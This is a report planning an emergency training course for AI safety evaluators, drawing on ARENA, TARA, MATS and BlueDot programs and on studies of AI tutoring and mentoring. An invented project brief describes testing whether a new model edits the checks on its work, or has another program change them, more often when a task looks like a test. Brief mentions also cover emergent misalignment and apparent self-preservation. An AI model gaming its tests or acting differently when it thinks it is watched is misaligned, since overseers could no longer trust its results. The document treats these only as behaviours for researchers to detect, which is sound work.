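After the seventh run, ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote a new chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises that take one or two days each. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Another covers investigator agents, AI agents that probe a model for problems. These two sets are closer to the work an emergency would require than anything in the reinforcement learning week, though ARENA often revises its material because it ages quickly.

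### How a set exercise replaces a teacher

The following exercise is invented, but an emergency course could use one like it. The recruit has to measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The course provides 200 questions and code that asks each one, objects to the answer, and saves the model's reply. One function is missing, which is the one that calculates the score:

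score = correct answers the model abandoned / questions it answered correctly at first

The recruit writes the function and runs it on a test of ten made-up conversations that the course team prepared. In eight of them the model is right at first, and in two of those it gives in, so the score should be 2/8, or 25%. Many people would divide by all ten and get 20%. The test would then fail and prompt the recruit to check whether they had counted questions that the model got wrong from the start.

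If that isn't enough, the recruit can open a first hint, which explains why those questions don't belong in the calculation, and then a second, which outlines the code. The full solution comes last, with a paragraph on why the team wrote it that way. The recruit then runs the finished evaluation on a public model. The course team has already run it 20 times on the same model, so the recruit can check whether the result falls within the usual range.

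In the last step, the recruit looks for a planted fault. Suppose a second model first answers 160 questions correctly, then gives in on 24 of them, a score of 15%. In 12 other conversations it replies, "You could argue for B, but I still think it's A." The scoring code records the first letter it finds, so it counts these 12 as giving in, and the score rises to 36/160, or 22.5%. The code passes every test because the made-up conversations used tidier replies, so the recruit can find the fault only by reading the transcripts.

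The written message that comes with a failed test matters. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) covers 6,693 submissions from 215 students who received AI-written feedback. Hints in plain language were associated with higher completion rates and faster progress to a correct solution. Feedback in the form of test cases had weak effects overall, and even valid test cases didn't reduce the number of further attempts. The students were beginners, and experienced engineers would probably get more from a failed test.

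That study is also a reason to write the tests early and check them by hand. Only 66% of the AI-written test cases were valid, while 92.5% of the text hints were helpful. An afternoon spent trying to pass a faulty test takes up a tenth of a recruit's working week.

### Pair programming and teaching assistants

ARENA's participants do the exercises in pairs. In pair programming, one person types while the other checks the code and thinks ahead, and they swap regularly. Partners can answer each other's simpler questions, so fewer questions reach the staff. One participant in the seventh run told ARENA that they hadn't expected to learn so much from other participants.

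The choice of partner matters. ARENA gives everyone a two-minute form at the end of each day, and uses the answers about pairing in an algorithm that looks for the partners each person works with best. TARA, the part-time program that uses ARENA's curriculum, changed the pairs every week to expose people to different learning styles. Some participants didn't fully engage with their partner, and some felt that a gap in skill held them back. An emergency course could use the results of its three-day trial to match people of similar skill from the start.

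Teaching assistants are still needed, mostly for problems the writers didn't foresee. A recruit's computer may fail to run the software, or the code may pass the tests even though the recruit misunderstands why it works. Participants in ARENA's seventh run praised the assistants for patiently explaining things several times. They also liked that lecturers kept to the core material instead of following every question, which a newcomer would find hard to do alone.

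*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests dropping the teaching and the assistants. Participants would go straight into short research sprints after passing a test, for example one with 30 questions on four notebooks of exercises and a pass mark of 80%. The test would suit an emergency course because it is quick to mark and would show who had done the work. But recruits would still have questions during the sprints, and without assistants they would ask the mentors.

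### What participants thought they had learned

ARENA asked all 29 participants in its seventh run to rate themselves out of 10 at the start and on the last day. They also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material to the same level on their own.

| Week | Average rating before | Average rating after | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (optional) | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
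| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 |

On these estimates, four taught weeks replaced about 9.4 weeks of studying alone. Estimates from participants in ARENA's fifth run totaled 9.3 weeks. The agreement shows that people answer the question consistently, but both groups could have misjudged the time in the same way.

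The ratings are weak evidence of skill. ARENA told participants that 10 meant "a complete expert", and by the end of the seventh run they rated their confidence in designing evaluations at 9.3, though one week is too short to make someone nearly a complete expert. When asked, about a third said they had overestimated their knowledge at the start, and another third said they had underestimated it. The figures for the first week also include the six people who skipped it.

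Self-ratings can miss real learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed some undergraduates to use AI while they studied an unfamiliar subject. The students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test, but both groups rated their own knowledge almost the same. If ratings can miss a difference between two groups on the same day, we shouldn't use them to decide which week of ARENA taught people the most.

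The estimates of time spent learning alone are also guesses, but the differences between course weeks are large and appear in both runs. By the seventh run's estimates, attending saved people 2.2 weeks on interpretability and 2.0 on reinforcement learning, so people probably need a teacher most for these subjects. Neither is necessary for running an existing evaluation, so the emergency course can drop most of both and save its teaching assistants a lot of work.

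That means cutting interpretability, the part people like best. Fifteen of the 29 participants chose it as their favourite subject, and four chose evaluations. Almost a third of the people in the sixth run told ARENA that the course was too short, partly because they wanted a second week of interpretability. They were preparing for careers in which some of them will need it, but a recruit who has to run tests next Monday doesn't need it.

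### The same exercises with other staff

TARA's first round is the best test of whether ARENA's material works without ARENA's staff. It ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025 with one teaching assistant, who worked remotely. Of the 21 people who started, 19 finished, meaning they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project.

TARA's Saturday sessions ran from 9:30 to 5:00, or 105 hours over 14 weeks including lunch. Participants studied for about three and a half more hours a week until the project phase, bringing the total to around 143 hours, or three and a half full-time weeks. TARA covered roughly one day of the ARENA curriculum each Saturday and left out reinforcement learning because the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks.

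TARA spent A$18,880, or A$899 per participant, and estimates that each extra participant would have cost about A$382 until it needed another assistant. These figures are too low to plan with because volunteers organised the round and the venues were free. One organiser commented that in-person fellowships normally cost perhaps 5 to 15 times as much as the TARA model, and that this round was even cheaper for unusual reasons.

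Participants put their chance of finishing the curriculum alone at 41.8% on average. If that is accurate, about eight of the 19 would have finished without the program. They had just enjoyed the program, which may have biased their estimates, but the result suggests that publishing the exercises isn't enough and that people also need fixed hours, a partner and a deadline. Recruits in an emergency would have all of these and would also be paid.

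For the three-week final project, some participants wrote benchmarks for Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations. They had spent only three Saturdays on evaluations, after seven or eight on other subjects. This is encouraging for the emergency course, but TARA doesn't report how much correction the code needed. TARA suggests offering ready-made project proposals next time, which the emergency course would have to do anyway.

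TARA tracked 15 of its 2025 graduates, and nine of them found a fellowship or a safety role within a year, according to Zac Broeren, who advertised a later round. If the 19 graduates of the first round were the only ones that year, between 47% and 68% of all graduates found one, depending on how many of the four untracked graduates did. Kyriacos (2026) reports that TARA had accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first round of 2026. TARA couldn't have grown like that if it depended on one exceptional teacher.

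Two students at Aalto University in Finland ran ARENA's curriculum as a summer program, with remote learning followed by an in-person project week. According to *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, one was a doctoral student in mathematics who had been admitted to ARENA's fifth run, and the other was a bachelor's student. If people at that stage can organise the course, recent graduates of an emergency course could help teach the next group.

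The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) first held its two-week Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx) in January 2025. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) describes a condensed ARENA course on transformers and interpretability, with a short introduction to reinforcement learning. OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2* says participants will build a small version of GPT-2 from scratch and replicate a paper or two. These are advertisements, so they show only what the organisers thought would fit into two weeks. ARBOx keeps the subjects that are hardest to learn alone, which makes sense for a career course, but neither advertisement mentions evaluations, which recruits need most.

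### Whether AI can do some of the teaching

If AI tutors work, an emergency course needs fewer people to answer questions. The largest recent experiment, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), lasted one hour per student and used questions from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. It randomly assigned 2,383 people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. Both kinds of tutoring raised scores more than the videos did, and the advantage for AI tutoring was about six percentage points, or one or two extra correct answers out of 27.

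AI tutors did 0.58 points worse than human tutors, with a 90% range from 2.18 points worse to 1.03 points better. Northcutt and colleagues had decided to call the two equivalent if the whole range fell within 4.09 points either way. It did for the two sections combined and for mathematics alone, but not for verbal alone. An AI session cost between seven cents and $21, depending on the model, compared with about $75 for a human tutor. The researchers work for Handshake AI, and the human results probably depend on a small number of tutors.

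Trials in British schools also suggest that AI tutoring helps students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) compared tutoring by a specially trained model with tutoring by humans alone for 165 pupils. Pupils tutored by the model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those tutored by humans alone. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations in science over ordinary revision, but 31% of its students never took the final test, and dropout was higher in the group without the tutor.

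All three trials used questions with known answers. The course's set exercises are similar, so an AI tutor should help with those. None of the trials tested whether AI can teach someone to judge a doubtful result.

Programmers who let AI do the work can learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 experienced Python users up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library new to them. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without using AI.

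The people with AI weren't significantly faster, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 25. They scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. In the paper itself the gap is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is the skill recruits most need to keep because they will spend much of their time looking for mistakes in agents' code.

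Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who had the assistant write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who kept asking it to fix or check their code took 31 minutes and averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and solved their own errors took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two who let the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code had the best scores, averaging 86%.

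Those groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the more capable or curious may have asked better questions. Everyone took the quiz straight away, so the study doesn't show how long the difference lasts. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because users don't have to think about what to ask.

A smaller study found a similar pattern. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 programming students with ChatGPT scored 89% on a coding assessment, while 26 without it scored 69%. But immediately afterwards, only 48% of those with ChatGPT could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others.

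Contractor and Reyes found more hopeful results. Their students with AI still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those without it on a test a week later, though that estimate is uncertain. The average effect in 14 other experiments was 0.19. The results depended on how students used AI. Those who had it write their essay submitted much better essays than students without it, but that advantage had disappeared a week later when they wrote alone. Students who used AI mainly for explanations kept most of their gain on the test.

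The best evidence that an AI tool's design affects learning comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand school students, which Fan (2026) reviews in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. An ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores. Fan points out that this shows an effect of the tool's design. Many results fit the explanation that the cause is how much thinking the student does, but researchers haven't yet shown this.

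### When recruits should use AI

Recruits should make the first attempt themselves at any task they will later have to check in an agent's work. In the exercise above, they should write the scoring function and read the transcripts themselves. Once they have an answer, they should ask an AI tutor to criticise it. Another trial that Fan reviews divided the work in the same way, though it taught empathy rather than programming. In that trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

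The course's own tutor should give hints and explanations before solutions, like the version that did no harm in Bastani's trial. But it shouldn't hold back help for long. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those given direct advice had roughly three times the odds of revising their work as those given questions to reflect on, and a mixture of both worked best. Fifteen minutes without progress seems long enough to wait before opening the solution, but that number is a guess.

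Recruits can use AI as much as they like for tasks unrelated to the lesson. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot, only 60% of the people without AI finished in time, partly because they got stuck on basic Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main study. An emergency course has even less reason to let recruits lose an hour to a syntax error or a failed installation.

After the exercises, recruits should practise with the same agents they will use at work. The agent runs an evaluation, and the recruit has to find and explain the faults in it. Recruits can also borrow a habit from the two people with the highest quiz scores and accept code they didn't write, as long as they keep asking about it until they can defend every step.

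Telling people not to use AI won't be enough when the course needs to know what they can do alone. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite clear warnings. The researchers solved this by moving to a platform where they could record screens. The emergency course should likewise hold one short, supervised test.

A short lesson on how to ask AI for help is worth including. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction improved the way programming students prompted AI for learning. The students were randomly assigned one of four lessons, ranging from a brief reminder to writing their own prompts with automated feedback. Better prompts don't guarantee better programming, but the lesson takes very little time.

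The tutor also shouldn't run on the model under investigation. The course team could set it up on an older model that nobody suspects, and keep the written hints and solutions in case every model has to be switched off.

### What to keep, shorten and drop

The table applies these results to the six jobs. Its choices are judgments, because nobody has compared a shortened ARENA with the full one. People leading projects or setting directions will already be researchers or experienced managers, so they will use the material mainly to catch up on the field and to see what the recruits have learned.

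| Job | Keep | Shorten | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an existing evaluation | Main dangers; using Inspect; scoring; reading transcripts; finding planted faults | How a transformer generates text, to half a day; RLHF, to an hour of reading | Interpretability exercises, reinforcement learning algorithms, capstone |
| Building a new evaluation | The whole evaluations week, including threat modelling; AI control; emergent misalignment; investigator agents | Transformers, to one day; the capstone, to designing a test for a model with a known fault | Most interpretability exercises, reinforcement learning algorithms |
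| Reproducing a result | PyTorch; a paper-replication tutorial; the week on the paper's own subject | Context, to the reading on that subject | The other subject weeks |
| Engineering on someone else's project | The project's own documentation and starter tasks; PyTorch for those who need it | Context, to one day; evaluations, to running one existing test | Everything else, unless the project uses it |
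| Leading a project | Context, with a facilitator | The evaluation exercises, to one day | Introductory coding exercises, capstone |
| Setting a research direction | A briefing on the emergency; reading in unfamiliar areas | Context, to whatever they don't already know | All set exercises |

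## Teaching research judgment and deciding what mentors must do

Set exercises can teach recruits to find a planted fault. In an emergency, a recruit may have to decide, without an answer key, whether an odd result comes from a dangerous model, a broken test or chance. Recruits take much longer to learn to make that kind of decision, and they depend on a mentor until they can.

Mentoring covers at least seven tasks. A mentor helps a newcomer choose a question and plan an experiment, looks for faults in the experiment, helps interpret the results, and advises when to stop. Mentors also teach the field's standards, such as comparing any new method with the simplest alternative, and they vouch for newcomers to employers and other teams. Mentors would have little time for these tasks in an emergency, so the course should use documents, other people or AI systems for as many of them as possible.

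### Why code comes quickly and judgment slowly

In 2025 Neel Nanda described a three-stage route into mechanistic interpretability. In the first stage, which lasts at most a month, the newcomer builds a small transformer, tries the field's main techniques on it, and gets a rough idea of the published research. Nanda tells people to move on after a month even though they won't feel ready. He often sees academics spend months reading papers before they write any code.

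In the second stage, which takes two to four weeks, the newcomer does a series of throwaway projects of one to five days each. A typical project repeats a published result and then extends it, for example by checking whether a finding about why models refuse requests holds for a newer model. Choosing a good question doesn't matter yet. After each project, the newcomer spends at least an hour working out what went wrong.

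In the third stage, newcomers work in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint they move to something else unless the project is going very well, so only promising projects become long ones. In this stage they also start to practise choosing questions and writing up results.

Nanda orders these skills by how soon each one gives feedback. A researcher learns within minutes whether code runs, but needs days to find out whether they understand a concept well enough to explain it, and weeks to find out whether they ran the right experiments or should have dropped the project. They may not know for months whether an idea was worth pursuing.

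Someone who gets feedback on their code every ten minutes gets it 240 times in a 40-hour week, but finding out whether a research direction was any good can take two weeks, which allows only six results in 12 weeks. Those six are also hard to learn from, since a good idea can fail because of bad luck or a bug.

This is Nanda's impression from supervising people, not a measurement. He notes that even the quick skills have parts that are slow to learn. Most people soon learn to read the result of a single experiment, but take far longer to learn to notice when it doesn't support their claim. Newcomers also tend to become confident in their ideas before they can recognise the bad ones.

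The first two stages take up to eight weeks, so an emergency course can keep their order but would have to shorten them. It can also use Nanda's exercises for getting feedback sooner, most of which rely on a mentor's opinion instead of the eventual outcome. Before a meeting, the newcomer writes down what they expect the mentor to say, then asks about any differences. They can also rate a list of 20 ideas and compare their ratings with the mentor's. Without a mentor, they can read the introduction to a paper, guess the methods and results, and then read on to check.

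The course team could prepare a larger set of these before an emergency. Mentors would describe 30 decisions from old projects, such as whether to run a bigger experiment or give up, and record what they chose and why. A recruit could work through ten in an afternoon. Recruits could also learn the mentors' prejudices, and Nanda warns that many mentors have poor research judgment. It would be safer to use projects whose outcome is known.

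### How Nanda's training phase shortens the route

The five-week training phase that Nanda uses to choose his MATS fellows is a shorter version of this route. In the round that ended in December 2023, 30 people spent the first three weeks watching him do research live, hearing lectures on the main techniques, and helping him brainstorm open problems. They also read papers in groups, argued about whether interpretability was useful, and did a lot of pair programming. They then did a research sprint, after which Nanda chose ten people for the main program. The pairs he accepted continued the same project.

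The training phase shortens the month of basics to three weeks and replaces the series of throwaway projects with one sprint. It can do this partly because everyone studies the same narrow subject. A live session also takes Nanda no more time with 30 people watching than with one.

But the ten who stayed still had ten weeks of mentored research to do. After five weeks Nanda knew whom he wanted to supervise, which takes less confidence than trusting them to work alone. Live demonstrations and work in pairs seem the most useful parts to copy for recruits running evaluations, because both spread an expert's habits without individual meetings.

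### What fellows and mentors reported at MATS

In MATS's summer 2023 program, 61% of fellows reported that at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. The following winter, MATS asked fellows to name the most valuable part. Mentorship came first with 38%, and half of the remaining fellows chose their peers. The questions are too different to show whether mentors had become less important, and we can't infer from either how fellows would have done without a mentor. Fellows could also have counted an introduction to an employer as value, not just a lesson in experimental design.

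Mentors achieved this in little time. In the winter program, they spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow, and an average of three. Some mentors focused on the broad direction, while others went into the details. About a quarter of the summer fellows had complete control over their direction, and another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one. So newcomers often don't choose their own question, even in a program meant to develop independent researchers.

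MATS first tried research managers in their present role in autumn 2023, with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. Each week, the manager sent Perez a short report on his fellows' progress and problems. MATS liked the results and offered the service to most mentors that winter.

By the end of the ten-week winter program, the median fellow thought that meeting a research manager had given them ten extra productive hours. The median mentor reported gaining four hours, or 24 minutes a week. The averages were higher, at 21 and 8.9 hours, because a few people reported much larger gains. All of these figures are the respondents' own guesses, and the totals suggest that only about 15 mentors answered.

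Most mentors (57%) said they probably would not have spent their own time giving the same help if there had been no research manager. This helps explain why mentors saved so little time, since the managers were mostly doing work that would otherwise not have happened. An emergency course should still hire research managers, because they keep projects moving and can tell a mentor which recruit is stuck, but it shouldn't expect them to free mentors for other work.

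Forty percent of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience. A reader of MATS's account argued that fellows should gradually take over writing the weekly reports, because keeping a supervisor informed is an important skill. MATS replied that fellows were already very short of time. With only six weeks available, MATS's answer is better, and the recruit should tell the manager what happened rather than write the report.

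### What alumni credit

Alumni also named the ways MATS had helped them in the voluntary survey from the third quarter of 2025, which the unsigned MATS analyses cover. They named greater research or technical skill most often, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé had 30, professional connections 24, a mentor's reference 21, and individual support from MATS staff 13.

According to the text under the table, connections and résumés "dominate the list" and alumni mention skills less often. This misdescribes the ranking. It makes more sense if the writer was grouping answers, since résumés, connections and references together have 75 mentions. But the same person could have chosen all three, so we can't conclude that more alumni credit these than credit skills.

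Much of what alumni valued was help getting a job. Recruits in an emergency would already have one, so the figures for MATS mentors probably overstate how much mentoring these recruits would need. People who got a job through a mentor's reference may also have been especially keen to answer.

### Knowledge that mentors can't easily write down

Researchers know some things that they struggle to explain, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins published a well-known study of it, about British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. A Canadian laboratory had already built one, and the designs were in print.

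Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built one, for example through visits or phone calls. Advice from go-betweens who had never built one wasn't enough, and some groups failed even with good contacts.

Collins later explained that one of the hidden details was the length of certain wires in the laser, which had to be short. At first nobody realised that this mattered. People who copied a working laser made them short without thinking about it, but someone who worked from the circuit diagram could put the parts wherever was convenient and end up with a laser that didn't work.

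Alignment researchers can avoid much of this problem by sharing their code and data. Nanda warns that each open model needs its conversations in a particular format, and that the wrong format is easy to miss because it may make the model's answers only slightly worse. A recruit who runs an experienced team's code gets the right format without having heard of the problem, much like the people who copied the short wires. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* provides two code repositories that Perez's MATS fellows use, one with shared tools and one with examples of their use. It also gives separate advice for quick sprints, which test whether a project is likely to work, and for longer projects.

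Copying is less reliable when recruits are testing a new model, as they would be in an emergency, because the old format might no longer be right. They can check the format by first running a standard test and comparing their result with the developer's published score. A harder problem is that the code doesn't show which experiments its writers abandoned, or what made them suspicious of a result that looked fine.

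A study of a few laser laboratories may not apply to a different science. Some of the laser builders were rivals who answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so secrecy explains part of the difficulty. That part should be smaller in an emergency, when mentors would want the recruits to succeed.

The finding about go-betweens still suggests that a research manager who has never run an evaluation probably can't teach people how a good researcher reads a transcript, and an AI tutor may not be able to either. Recordings could help. Nanda posts videos of himself doing research, and before an emergency the mentors could record themselves reading 50 transcripts aloud and explaining what makes them stop and look again. This may pass on things they would never have thought to write down.

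### Who can take over each task

The table divides the seven tasks among different kinds of helper. No program has given the same task to more than one kind and compared the results, so the division is a judgment based on what the programs already do.

| Task | Written in advance | Research manager or peer | AI system | Left for the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A list of approved questions | Matching recruits to questions | Suggesting additions to the list | Deciding which questions matter in this emergency |
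| Planning the experiment | A detailed brief | Marking changes to the plan against a rubric | Criticising a draft | Approving designs that nobody has used before |
| Finding faults | A list of known traps | Repeating the run and reading random transcripts | Looking for bugs and listing possible faults | Faults that aren't on any list |
| Interpreting results | What each expected result would mean | Offering another explanation | Offering another explanation | Surprising results, and any result that someone will act on |
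| Deciding to stop | A time limit | Enforcing the limit | Reminders | Exceptions |
| Teaching standards | Good and bad reports, with comments | Teaching assistants' feedback | Questions about set exercises | Recording examples before the emergency |
| Vouching for the recruit | A record of their results on planted faults | A report on how reliable they are | None | Deciding that they need less checking |

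The evidence is best for planning. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, every MATS fellow had to submit a research plan explaining which danger they were addressing and how. Ten MATS alumni marked the plans against a rubric and gave the fellows comments. This shows that people with only a little more experience than the fellows can review research plans, but it doesn't show how closely their marks would have matched a mentor's.

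Nanda has also written rules for when to stop. He advises researchers to try a different approach if they have learned nothing in two hours of exploring, and to think seriously about changing projects after two days without learning anything new. A research manager can enforce limits like these without understanding the science. They don't help with the opposite mistake of giving up too soon, which the AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test made.

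The evidence on using AI models to criticize research is mixed. Models tend to flatter the person asking, so Nanda recommends telling them that someone else did the work and wants a harsh review. Even so, in September 2025 he thought that using this to attack a hypothesis "probably won't work, but might be helpful". Today's models are much better. But a recruit in a hurry might respond to criticism by only adding caveats, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did, so somebody has to check that the recruit fixes the problem.

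There is no evidence that anyone can replace an experienced researcher in interpreting results. Vouching for a recruit is easier in an emergency because nobody is writing references. The mentor only has to decide whose results need less checking, and can base that on the recruit's record.

### A project brief written in advance

A mentor can do most of the planning before an emergency by writing one- to two-page project briefs that let a recruit start work without a meeting. The example below is invented.

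| Part of the brief | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the new model cheat less often when a task looks like a test? |
| Method | Give the model 200 coding tasks in two versions, an ordinary one and one with signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company. Count how often it edits the checks on its work instead of fixing the code |
| Baselines | The previous model on the same tasks; the new model on ordinary versions with harmless changes of wording |
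| Known traps | The scoring program counts refusals as honest work; the conversation format is wrong for this model; the test-like tasks are also easier; the recruit reads only the most striking transcripts |
| Stopping rule | End after three working days. Pause and repair the scoring program if a check of 40 transcripts by hand finds more than two errors |
| Review points | Mentor, 15 minutes, before the first run; another recruit, after a pilot of 40 tasks; mentor, 30 minutes, before the result leaves the team |

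The baselines are needed because models often behave a little differently when someone rewords a prompt. If harmless changes affect the cheating rate as much as signs of a test do, the recruit hasn't found anything interesting.

A newcomer could easily misread the pilot. Suppose the model cheats on 8 of the 40 ordinary tasks and 4 of the 40 test-like ones. It seems to cheat half as often when it might be being watched, which would be alarming. But if we treat the two sets as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2 × 0.8/40 + 0.1 × 0.9/40), or about 0.08. The gap of 0.10 is only 1.3 times that, so it could well be chance. With all 200 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.035, and the same gap would be 2.8 times as large. The brief should therefore have recruits use the pilot only to check that the test works.

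The mentor can also decide in advance how to interpret the full results. If the gap is at least ten percentage points and harmless rewording changes the rate by less than five, the recruit tells the mentor the same day. If the gap is smaller, the recruit reports that the test found no large difference. The test is too small to show that the model behaves the same in both situations, so the recruit should not claim that it does.

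Recruits take anything else to the mentor. For example, the model might leave the checks alone but get another program to change them, which the scoring program would count as honest. A brief can't list every such case, so recruits still have to read transcripts and notice when something doesn't fit.

With this brief, a recruit needs 45 minutes of the mentor's time over three days. The mentor might need an afternoon to write it, but several recruits and teams testing later models could use it. The main risk is that everyone answers the wrong question. When an emergency begins, the mentors should spend their first hours deciding which briefs apply and writing any that are missing.

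### BlueDot's project sprints

BlueDot already runs short projects with written guidance and little mentoring. In its *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, participants spend 25 hours going from an idea to a published write-up, although some BlueDot material still gives 30. Groups of about eight meet online for an hour each week with an AI safety expert, who helps them narrow and improve their ideas. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, repeated existing evaluations in Inspect, and fixed problems in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability.

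BlueDot Impact pays mentors for about five hours in each of four sessions, one for the group meeting and four for individual help, according to *Mentor*, its advertisement for the role. For a group of eight, that is 2.5 hours of mentor time per participant, or six minutes for each hour of a 25-hour project. The median MATS fellow had about three minutes per hour, assuming a 40-hour week. BlueDot's participants therefore get at least as much help per hour of work, and the total is small only because the projects are short.

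BlueDot tells mentors to expect participants who have the technical skills but don't know the field well, and who will ask what is worth working on, which tools to use and whom to talk to. BlueDot has already put some of this guidance in writing. In an earlier version of the sprint, it provided a list of ideas, asked participants to test their idea quickly before committing to it, and had the group help each person choose. It also has a guide that takes an experienced engineer through a first project in less than a week.

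The projects are cheap, too. BlueDot Impact reports 77 small grants totalling a little over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most paid for computing and model fees, typically a few hundred dollars, so that people could run evaluations, train small models or repeat published work.

BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists many blog posts that look like write-ups from the sprint. One reproduces a study of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, and another audits a benchmark for moral sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear about right and wrong). Judging by the titles, participants often repeat, check or extend existing work, which is also what most recruits would do.

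BlueDot makes mentors responsible for getting everyone in their group to publish a write-up by the end. This suits people who need something to show employers, but the write-ups are not evidence that the results are correct. An emergency course should have a different completion requirement, such as another recruit repeating the result from the written instructions.

BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises leaving all the programming to AI because the hours are so few. Nanda's 2025 guidance is more cautious and recommends rewriting the key experiments by hand before publishing, in case the AI's code contains a silly mistake. In an emergency, an agent could write most of the code while the recruit writes a separate version of the scoring function. That function is usually short, and if the two versions give different scores, at least one of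 them is wrong.

### The case for starting early, and the case against

BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* answers "Probably yes if you can code", which means being comfortable completing a simple programming project alone. Professional experience isn't necessary. Nanda also thinks the barriers are low, at least in interpretability, where experiments are quick and don't need much computing. He believes people learn more about whether the work suits them from a weekend on a small project than from a lot of reading.

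Simple methods can also answer important questions. A project that Nanda supervised looked at apparent self-preservation, in which a model seems to act to protect itself. The team read the model's reasoning and varied the prompt, and needed nothing more complicated to conclude that the behaviour wasn't the self-preservation people had assumed. A recruit could learn those techniques in a few days, but it took an experienced researcher to know that they were worth trying first.

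The usual complaint about hurried newcomers, that they repeat standard methods, matters much less in an emergency, when a team often needs someone to run a standard test correctly on a new model. Nanda sees people join the field and take up topics that most researchers have already moved on from, because they are catching up on older papers. This wastes their time if they hope to make a discovery.

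Misreading results is the more serious problem. Nanda tells newcomers to be more skeptical of exciting results, because most true results are dull and a fair number of false ones are exciting. Experienced researchers also make this mistake. In one example he gives, researchers tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by pushing its internal activity in a particular direction. They thought the direction was meaningful, but later work found that a random one worked just as well, because the push was strong enough to break the model.

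An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect an emergency. Suppose recruits investigate 100 suspicions about a model, and ten of them are correct. If the recruits confirm eight of those ten but also wrongly confirm 10% of the other 90, they will raise 17 alarms, nine of them false. Whenever most suspicions are wrong, even fairly careful people will raise a lot of false alarms.

Checks by other recruits are most useful here. If a second recruit repeated each run and caught two-thirds of the false alarms without rejecting any real ones, the mentor would see 11 alarms, eight of them real. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take less than four hours. Two real problems would still be hidden among the results that raised no alarm, so the mentor should also read a few of those, chosen at random.

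## Working out the staff, the timetable and the break-even point

Suppose the organisers of an emergency course accept 300 of the several hundred engineers who offer to help. They need to know how many experienced people the course would take away from the emergency work, and how long the emergency must last before the recruits' work makes up for the lost time.

### Staff for 300 recruits

MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. At that ratio, 300 recruits would need 250 mentors. A public count in September 2025 found about 620 people at 68 organisations that work on technical AI safety. The course would need 40% of those people as mentors, or a third if the field has kept growing at its estimated rate of 21% a year.

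The count is rough. It includes only 40 people at Anthropic, though the company was moving far more than that into safety work by autumn 2026, and it leaves out many university researchers outside safety organisations. It also lists one organisation twice and includes the staff of training programs, who may not do research. Even if the true number is 1,000, a quarter of the field would be mentoring.

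Counting mentors exaggerates the problem, however, because mentoring takes up a small part of a mentor's week. Longterm Wiki puts it at one to two hours a week for each fellow. At two hours, 300 recruits need 600 hours a week, the full-time work of 15 people. But each of those 15 would have 20 recruits, far more than a MATS mentor normally takes. The ratio at MATS changes from year to year. In summer 2025, MATS had 57 mentors for 98 fellows, and at that ratio 300 recruits would need about 175 mentors.

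The number of teaching assistants the course needs is harder to work out. In ARENA's seventh run, a head teaching assistant and five others taught 29 participants. The five took turns, though one was there every week. ARENA doesn't report how many worked at once, but it was probably at least two and can't have been more than six. At that ratio, 300 recruits would need 21 to 62 assistants. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a round in which one remote assistant served 21 people. At that ratio, 300 recruits would need only 15.

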